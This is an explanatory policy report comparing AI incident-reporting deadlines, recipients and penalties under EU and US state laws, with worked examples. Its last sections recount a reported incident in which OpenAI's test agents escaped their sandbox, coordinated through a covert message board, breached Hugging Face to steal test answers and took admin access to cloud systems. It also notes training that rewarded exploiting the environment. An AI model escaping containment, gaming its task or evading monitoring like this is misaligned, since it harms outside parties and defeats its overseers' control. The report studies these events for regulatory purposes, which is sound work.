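# AI incident reporting deadlines and the speed at which released AI systems change

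## What is an incident report, and how can an AI system change after its release?

An AI incident report is a notice to a public authority that an AI system played a part in a defined kind of harm or dangerous event. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and SB 53, a California law in effect since 1 January 2026, require developers to file these reports. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to a comparison of the four laws by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Developers have between 24 hours and 15 days to file the first report, depending on the law and the harm.

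The system can change during those days. Developers train released models further, systems store notes from earlier work and act on them later, and companies connect systems to new tools. The report may therefore describe a version of the system that is no longer in use by the time an official reads it.

### Who reports, and to whom

EU law calls the developer the "provider". *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. A "deployer" uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. An employer that buys a program for screening job applications is a deployer, and the company that sells the program is the provider. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe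 at home is neither. The American laws place the duty to report on the "frontier developer".

In Europe, too, the provider has the main duty to report, but the deployer also has duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the reporting rule for "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duties. In the hiring example, somebody in the employer's personnel office may notice the problem, while the company that holds the technical records and can repair the program learns of it from the employer.

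Reports on high-risk systems go to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale. Reports on the most advanced general-purpose models go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. California's developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Act's term for a reportable event is "serious incident". It means an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

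- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" widens this a good deal. In one of the European Commission's examples, a recruitment program discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only the remaining applicants. The draft treats the program as a cause even though people made the hiring decisions. But the draft also narrows the rights category by requiring developers to report only infringements that interfere significantly with fundamental rights on a large scale.

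California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident". The California definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, covers four kinds of incident. In the first, someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its outputs), and death or injury results. In the second, a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results. In the third, a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law reserves that phrase for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way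 that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

So most reportable events are harms that have already happened. A "near miss" is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The term comes from the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that explains how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers the most advanced models. Under this chapter, a near miss may require a developer to revise its risk assessment, and the fuller reports that follow a serious incident should include data on near misses. A near miss alone does not start the time limit for an incident report.

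The first report under the Code gives the incident's dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the material that shows its involvement, what the developer has done or plans to do in response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can come later. California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

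### Assessment, notice of change, incident report

Authorities can learn about an advanced model from two other kinds of document, and the case for incident reports depends on the information those documents leave out.

Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the Code lists the serious risks the model could pose, studies them through tests and modelling, and decides whether each is acceptable. If any is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says this process ends only when every identified risk is acceptable. The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a document called a Model Report. California has a lighter requirement, that large developers publish a "transparency report" summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk.

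A developer uses a notice of change to tell the authority or the public that the released model is no longer the one described in the original paperwork. Both the Code and California law require such notice even if nobody has been harmed. Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report when a change gives it reasonable grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model.

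The incident report is the only one of these documents that is required only after something goes wrong, so it serves as a backstop. Tests before release can examine only the model that exists at the time. The European Commission's chapter accounts for this by telling developers to leave a safety margin for, among other things, "capability improvements after the time of assessment". A notice of change depends on the developer noticing the change and judging it important enough to report. The duty to report an incident requires neither foresight nor that judgement. It applies if the harm is of a listed kind and the developer learns that its system was involved, even if every earlier test found no problem.

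European lawmakers wrote the rule with changing systems in mind. *Recital 155* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says that providers should keep monitoring their products after sale, partly because some systems "continue to 'learn'" once in use. In the same context, it says that providers should report incidents.

A backstop of this kind works only after someone has been harmed, and it depends on evidence that may not last. The Code's preamble warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered, and that some of it may be gone or overwritten by the time the developer becomes aware of the incident. It therefore asks developers to keep records before any incident happens.

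### Model and system, capability and propensity

Two distinctions help in saying what exactly has changed.

A model is the trained core, in practice a very large file of weights. A system is what people use, and it consists of the model and the software around it, including at least some interface. On its help pages for the Act, the European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as a system because it also has an interface.

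The legal duties follow the same distinction. The rule for high-risk products concerns systems, while SB 53 and the Code concern models. The division isn't clean, because the Code also covers some of what surrounds a model. Under the Code, a version with access to different tools counts as another version of the same model, and developers should consider the software into which others may build the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it.

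Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. CSET gives the example of a model's tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as facts. A model that can give the correct dose of a medicine may still invent one in some of its answers. An update that makes this happen more often makes the model more dangerous without giving it any new capability. The Code adds the term "affordances" for what a model's circumstances allow it to do, which depends on the tools and computing power it can use and how closely people supervise it.

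The distinction between capability and affordance matters less for a whole system, because an assistant that gains a tool can do something it could not do before. In the broad sense, capability change after release means any change in what a system can do once it is in use, whether or not anyone has changed its weights.

### Three routes of change

A developer can change a released AI system by updating its model's weights. For example, the developer of a translation app might train its model further on corrections that users typed in last week, and replace the old version overnight. The app may then correctly translate a phrase it got wrong the day before. Some other phrase may have got worse, and nobody will know until a user runs into it. Training a model that is already in use is called continual training, and each saved version of the weights is called a checkpoint. Every user the developer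 moves to the new checkpoint gets the same change.

A released AI system can change by storing new memories, even if its weights stay the same. For example, a household assistant might store a note that one of the children has a nut allergy, then read the note again when a parent asks for a birthday menu. If the note names the wrong child, the mistake recurs each time the assistant reads it, but only in that household. The developer may not know that the note exists.

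An AI system can change after its release when its scaffold changes. The scaffold is the software around the model: its instructions, its tools, the loop it runs in and its links to other agents. For example, an office assistant might draft emails for an employee to check until the company's IT department gives it permission to send them itself. The model and its memory are the same as before, but mistakes the employee used to catch can now reach customers. The deployer made this change without involving the developer, who would have to report a serious incident.

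The law accounts for most of these changes. Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's chapter gives examples of changes that can call a model's safety case into question: further training, access to additional tools, and more computing power spent on each answer. Further training changes the weights, and the other two normally change the scaffold. The examples don't include stored memory, but the list is open-ended, and a developer could hardly argue that memory falls outside it.

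### Which models the laws cover

The reporting duties apply only to the largest models, except under the European rule for high-risk systems. The laws identify these models mainly by how much computation was used to train them, measured as the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications.

The EU's class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning a model that can do many different tasks, is about as capable as the most advanced models, and could therefore do damage on a scale that affects the European market or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. METR notes that the AI Office may exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.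 They also warned that, at the current threshold, there could be hundreds of such models within a few years.

The American state laws use the term "frontier model" and set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Most of their obligations apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents.

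In AGORA's text of SB 53, the count of training operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer spent 9 × 10^25 operations on a model before release and spends another 2 × 10^25 on training it afterwards. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the model has become a frontier model while in use. Memory and scaffolds add nothing to this count, so a system could gain a great deal of ability through them without moving its model any closer to the threshold.

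### The question

The European Commission lists four aims for incident reporting under the AI Act: to warn authorities early of dangerous patterns, to make providers accountable, to let authorities order corrections in time, and to build public trust through openness. California's legislature wrote that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if a model develops capabilities that may threaten the public. Accountability and openness are still possible after a two-week delay, provided that somebody kept the records. Early warning and timely correction are more doubtful because they depend on the reported system still resembling the one in use, which it may not if a system changes within hours and a report can take 15 days.

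## How long does each law give, and who receives the report?

European rules base the reporting deadline on the kind of harm, so a provider has less time to report a badly damaged power grid than an injury. The American state laws set one general deadline and a 24-hour deadline for cases in which someone is still in danger. In December 2026, only California's duty and the EU's duty for the most advanced general-purpose models seem to have practical force.

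### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the text online as *Article 73*. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of either the provider or the deployer becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states.

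The deadline can therefore depend on how far a harm has spread. Suppose a credit-scoring program turns down large numbers of people because they live in certain neighbourhoods, in breach of EU rules against discrimination. The provider has 15 days to report this if it happens in one country, but only two days if it happens in three countries at the same time.

All these figures are upper limits. The provider must report "immediately" once it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. A provider that works out the cause on the second day can't lawfully wait until the fifteenth. After a death, the duty begins as soon as the provider suspects that its system was the cause.

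A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider that can't yet tell whether a power cut or similar disruption is irreversible should file an initial report anyway. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

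Article 73 doesn't list what a report must contain. The European Commission published a draft form for this purpose together with its draft guidance.

Deployers have much less time than providers. They must inform the provider "immediately", which under the draft guidance means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer should treat it as unreachable and file the report itself.

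The two-day limit for critical infrastructure may apply to fewer companies than it appears to, because Article 73 requires providers already subject to equivalent reporting duties to report only fundamental-rights cases. Operators of electricity, water and transport networks already report under other EU laws. One of these, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.

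The Commission's draft goes further and treats AI systems in these sectors as exempt in the same way. In the draft's example, a program that decides which districts lose power during a shortage systematically picks poor ones, which would still need a report under the AI Act because it concerns discrimination. But elsewhere the draft tells providers to treat some disruptions reported under NIS2 as serious incidents under the AI Act too. A software company that supplies a grid operator therefore can't be sure from the draft whether it has two days to report a blackout or no duty to report it under Article 73.

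For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. It doesn't cover AI components in cars and aircraft, which have separate safety laws.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It is best known for delaying the rules for high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as lifts or toys, or help keep such products safe.

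On paper, Article 73 has applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not move its date. The Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Chapter IX among the exceptions.

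In practice, Article 73 probably binds almost nobody yet, partly because the test that decides which systems count as high-risk is in the delayed part of the Act. The Omnibus also rewrote a transitional rule for systems already in use. Apart from its outright prohibitions, the Act now applies to the operators of a high-risk system released before the delayed rules start only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of a hiring program that went on sale in October 2026, for example, has no duty to report under Article 73 today, and will have none after December 2027 unless it significantly changes the program's design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

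Lawmakers seem to have thought of incident reporting as part of the same package as the high-risk rules, although leaving Article 73 off the list of delayed provisions could suggest that they did not want to delay it. In a passage on machinery in the same regulation, the European Union told the Commission to write equivalents of several high-risk rules, including Article 73, into machinery law by August 2028, so that they start at the same time as the high-risk rules.

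The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. Under Article 73, providers normally report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. If a provider doesn't know where that was, it should use the deployer's place of business, according to the Commission's draft. The national authority must then notify the Commission at once.

Under the new rule, providers report to the AI Office instead if the same company or group of companies developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, or if the system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. A company that builds a hiring assistant on its own model therefore reports to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds a similar assistant on a licensed model reports to a national authority. The time limits are the same for both. The rule has exceptions for several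 fields, including critical infrastructure, the courts and most regulated products. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lists the AI Office's wider role among the eight changes that companies should prioritise.

Some of the national authorities meant to receive reports did not exist when the Omnibus passed. Several member states had yet to appoint theirs in the summer of 2026, a year after the deadline for doing so, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had told the Commission their final choice of single point of contact.

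The guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in the summer of 2026 that the final version had still not appeared. The draft has "[…]" in place of several examples and criteria, and it leaves the overlap with other reporting laws for the Commission to settle later. Its 24-hour readings of "immediately" could therefore still change.

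The penalties depend on which authority receives the report. Each member state sets its own penalties for providers supervised by a national authority. For providers supervised by the AI Office, the Omnibus sets a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for any breach of the Act.

### The most advanced models in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, sets no deadline in days. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note from the law firm group act legal. The report goes to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, and must also cover possible corrective measures.

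This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, longer than the others. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, reports that the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act caps these fines, too, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

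The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into days. The European Commission's safety chapter sets four windows, each counted from the time the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage;
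- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

Three of these windows match Article 73. The five-day window has no counterpart there, and it covers events in which nobody has been hurt. Under the Code, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights even if the thief does nothing with them. California's law would not require a report in that case, because it counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

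The Code's deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase that the chapter doesn't define. The Code is also voluntary. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter and that Meta has declined. Meta must show in some other adequate way that it complies with the Act, and the legal standard for its reports is simply "without undue delay". Even a company that has signed would be fined for breaching Article 55, and missing a Code deadline would only be evidence of such a breach.

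The Code lists nine items of information to report. Seven are due in the initial report, and the other two can be submitted later. One is the root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other covers patterns found in the developer's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A developer that lacks some of the information must note in its report what is missing.

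The first report to the AI Office can therefore describe what happened without explaining why the model behaved as it did. An official who wants to know whether a newer version of the model has the same fault would find the explanation more useful.

Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks, adding missing items as they become available. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks.

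These steps can take months. If a developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious injury, the initial report is due by 16 March. If the developer files it on that day, updates are due by 13 April and 11 May. If it resolves the incident on 20 May, the final report is due by 19 July, 140 days after it learned of the model's involvement. The root cause analysis could also arrive that late if the developer needed the time to complete it. The Code does not limit how long an incident may stay unresolved, so the final report has no latest possible date.

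If several similar incidents happen within the reporting window, the developer may cover them all in the report on the first one, as long as it meets the deadline for that first incident. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

### California

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the developer must make this disclosure to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, which need not be the Office of Emergency Services.

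Article 73 requires a developer to report "immediately" once it knows the cause of an incident. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a developer that fully understands an incident on the first day may still take all 15 days to report it, unless someone is in imminent danger.

California gives developers more time to report than the Code does, but it requires less information. A California report needs four short items, while the Code calls for seven, due within two days in the most urgent cases. California never requires a root cause analysis. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", but it doesn't have to.

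Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the state a source other than the developer. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary, without names, of the incidents it has reviewed.

The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

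The gap between American and European penalties widens with a company's revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's 3% ceiling is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Both set a general reporting deadline of 72 hours, which is shorter than California's, and use the same 24-hour deadline as California for imminent danger.

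New York's reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. They contain the same four items as California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The new office can make its own rules and may add reporting requirements, so the list could grow. Before the law took effect, New York's legislature cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

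In Illinois, developers report to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single body. *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG, gives the same maximum penalties for Illinois as for New York. Neither KPMG nor METR lists any compulsory follow-up report in either state.

No US federal law requires frontier developers to report such incidents as of December 2026. The White House issued an executive order in December 2025 that aims at a single national framework and criticises "onerous" state laws, and it sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. KPMG considered it unclear in August whether the federal government would challenge the three state laws. If a federal reporting rule is introduced that is at least as strict, the state laws allow developers to follow it instead.

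### The rules side by side

| | EU: Article 73 | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Serious incident linked to a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | As in California | As in California |
| **Window** | Immediately, and at most 2 days (critical infrastructure, widespread infringement), 10 days (death) or 15 days (other) | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity breach), 10 (death) or 15 (other) | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
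| **Recipient** | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour disclosure | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour disclosure | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour disclosure |
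| **Contents** | Commission form, still a draft in summer 2026 | Code: seven items at once; root cause analysis and monitoring patterns may follow | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, any link to internal use | Same four items as California | Through a reporting channel that the state must set up |
| **Follow-up** | Complete report if the first was incomplete, with no fixed date | Code: update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Optional amended report | No compulsory report listed | No compulsory report listed |
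| **Maximum penalty** | Set by each member state; €15 million or 3% of turnover under the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Applies from** | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice probably December 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

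### One death, several deadlines

The same event can have a different reporting deadline in each place. Suppose an AI agent that runs on a frontier model is in use in Europe and across the United States. It escapes its developer's control and changes medicine orders at a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the death and its model's part in it at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027. This example assumes that every deadline runs from that moment, although the laws define the start differently.

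Reports are due to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 February. Under the Code, the AI Office must receive one by 11 February. California's Office of Emergency Services may not receive its report until 16 February, 12 days after the New York and Illinois deadline.

Small differences in the facts would change these dates. If the agent had broken into the hospital's network to reach the orders, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches could apply, making the European report due by 6 February. If the agent had also changed other patients' orders and those patients were still in danger, all three states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 2 February.

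## When does the clock start, and how long can a harm go unnoticed first?

In the hospital example, every deadline ran from when the developer learned of the patient's death and its model's part in it. The actual laws define the start in different ways, but they all count from when a company learns something, not from when the system changed or the harm occurred. If nobody notices a harm for three months, the developer misses no deadline in that time.

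### What a company must know

Under Article 73, the limits of two, 10 and 15 days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware of the serious incident". Within those limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a malfunction caused the harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it.

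The draft doesn't define "becomes aware", which could be read in two ways. Suppose the doors of a lift with an AI safety component crush a passenger's arm on a Monday. The component's maker hears about the injury on Tuesday. Ten days later, its engineers find that the component misread a door sensor. The 15 days could run from that Tuesday or from the engineers' discovery.

The Act's definition of a serious incident supports the later date. It includes only incidents that an AI system led to, so a company that knows only about the injury doesn't yet know of a serious incident. The draft's passage on power and water networks also supports the later date, because it covers a provider that becomes aware of both a serious disruption and its own system's role in causing it.

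But if the clock started on the later date, the 15-day limit would have almost no purpose. The company would learn of the serious incident and establish the causal link at the same moment, and would then have to report immediately anyway. The limit makes more sense if it starts on the Tuesday and gives the company 15 days to look for the cause. The Commission could settle this in its final guidance.

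It is also unclear whose knowledge starts the clock. If an employer notices that its hiring program rejects women and waits 12 days before telling the provider, the provider may have only three days left. The words "where applicable" could instead mean that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has taken over the provider's duties. The draft mostly mentions only the provider's awareness.

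The wording for the most advanced models is clearer. Under the Code of Practice, each reporting window starts only when developers "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A developer that reads in the news about a cyberattack by an unidentified AI agent has no deadline yet. The clock starts once the developer finds its own model in the records of the attack, even if it only suspects that the model caused the damage.

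California gives developers 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the public broadcaster KQED. "Discovering" raises the same problem as "becomes aware", because a developer may discover an event long before it discovers the facts that make the event reportable. New York's RAISE Act, at least in the version the legislature first passed in 2025, starts its 72 hours when a developer learns of an incident or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer with strong evidence could not delay the start by waiting for certainty.

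All these rules give a slow investigator more time than a fast one. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring developers to look for incidents. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users and other companies to tell them about problems. To make reporting less risky for developers, the Commission has also made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. But the Code sets no deadline for finding an incident or tracing it to a model.

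### The delay as a sum

The time between a change in a system and the first report about its effects has four parts:

total delay = (change to harm) + (harm to detection) + (detection to link with the model) + (link to report)

"Detection" here means that somebody, who may work for the developer, the victim or neither, notices that something has gone wrong. The "link" is the moment when the developer learns that its model was involved. The law limits only the time from the link to the report, but if the clock in Article 73 starts when the provider hears of the harm, the 15 days would also cover the search for the link.

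Suppose a developer that follows the Code updates its chatbot on 1 March 2027. The new version sometimes tells people to mix two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas when combined. The first injured user goes to hospital with lung damage on 11 March. Doctors treat her at once but see the injury as a household accident. On 8 April, a poison centre notices several similar cases. Its staff ask the patients what they were doing, and some mention the chatbot. On 22 April, the developer finds the conversations and confirms that its model gave the advice. The Code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, so the report is due by 7 May.

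| Part of the delay | Dates | Days | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to harm | 1 March to 11 March | 10 | None |
| Harm to detection | 11 March to 8 April | 28 | None |
| Detection to link with the model | 8 April to 22 April | 14 | None |
| Link to report | 22 April to 7 May | 15 | 15 days |
| **Total** | **1 March to 7 May** | **67** | |

Even if the developer had reported the problem on the day it found the conversations, the AI Office would have heard about it 52 days after the update. By then the developer might have replaced the faulty version, perhaps without knowing it was faulty.

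The time from harm to detection depends heavily on the kind of harm. People notice a blackout within seconds. A rejected job applicant sees only her own rejection, so discrimination by a hiring program may go unnoticed until someone compares results for hundreds of applicants. The time from detecting a harm to linking it to an AI system depends on who holds the records. The victim usually sees the damage first, but the developer has the logs of what its model did.

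### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case so far involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It ran them as agents in a sealed-off environment with no direct internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

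OpenAI published a technical report in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the dates of the early warnings from that report, and other sources supply the later dates:

- Late May: An OpenAI team sees agents accessing the internet without permission. It also sees an agent using an improvised message board.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to agents that are using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, and they decide that the test can go on.
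- 9 to 13 July: The agents break into Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.
- Week of 13 July: Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the intruder.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion. It knows that AI agents carried it out, but not which model they ran on.
- 19 July: OpenAI begins investigating a break-in within its own network and connects it to its hacking tests.
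- 20 July: OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that it has found. Hugging Face replies that it has already done so, and OpenAI realises that its own agents were the intruders.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

The entries for 19 and 20 July come from a software developer's blog post, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Willison adds that OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face on 16 July about the attack, without knowing that its own agents had carried it out. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the weekend of the attack until OpenAI told Hugging Face who was responsible, while Willison's dates give nine.

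The victim therefore detected the harm before the developer did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real threats from routine activity. The company then had other AI agents review more than 17,000 recorded events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

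Even with this fast analysis, Hugging Face could see what the agents had done but couldn't identify the model, or tell whether they ran on a commercial service or a freely available model. OpenAI had the records needed to find out. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the unusual activity internally, which is compatible with the other accounts if it refers to activity on OpenAI's own network. By the time the two companies compared notes, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack.

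The intrusion went undetected for about four to seven days, and another four to seven passed before OpenAI made the link. OpenAI made a voluntary public announcement a day later. Reporting laws limit this last delay, which was the shortest of the three.

On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents took control of a machine underlying OpenAI's test environment. Axios reports that they then gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. If OpenAI had recognised its own agents in Hugging Face's description, it might have stopped its tests in time to prevent this.

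The delay is much longer if counted from the first warning. OpenAI staff saw agents getting out in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face and seven or eight weeks before OpenAI made the link. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The staff lacked a reason to treat the signals as serious, since nobody outside the company had yet suffered any known harm.

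This case is evidence about how the clock works, but not about change after release, because OpenAI was testing the models internally. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. The case involved no update to a product in use, so it can't be used to measure the time between a change and a harm. OpenAI did find that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, but that finding is about how the company develops models.

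### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 was in force at the time. If it had covered the intrusion and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report it by 4 August. At a hearing in the state legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the case "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

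In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) pointed out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur here, such as death or injury. The intrusion could therefore qualify only as a model deceiving its developer, and a case must meet all three of that category's conditions.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible because the agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

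The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill within a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. But KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, which excludes only tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour itself.

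Arnold and Llerena found the remaining condition the hardest to satisfy. The incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which SB 53 limits to mass casualties or enormous damage. The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage. It did show that the agents could hack a real company without being instructed to, but Arnold and Llerena noted that most improvements in AI models also raise the possible consequences of the models' actions. They concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

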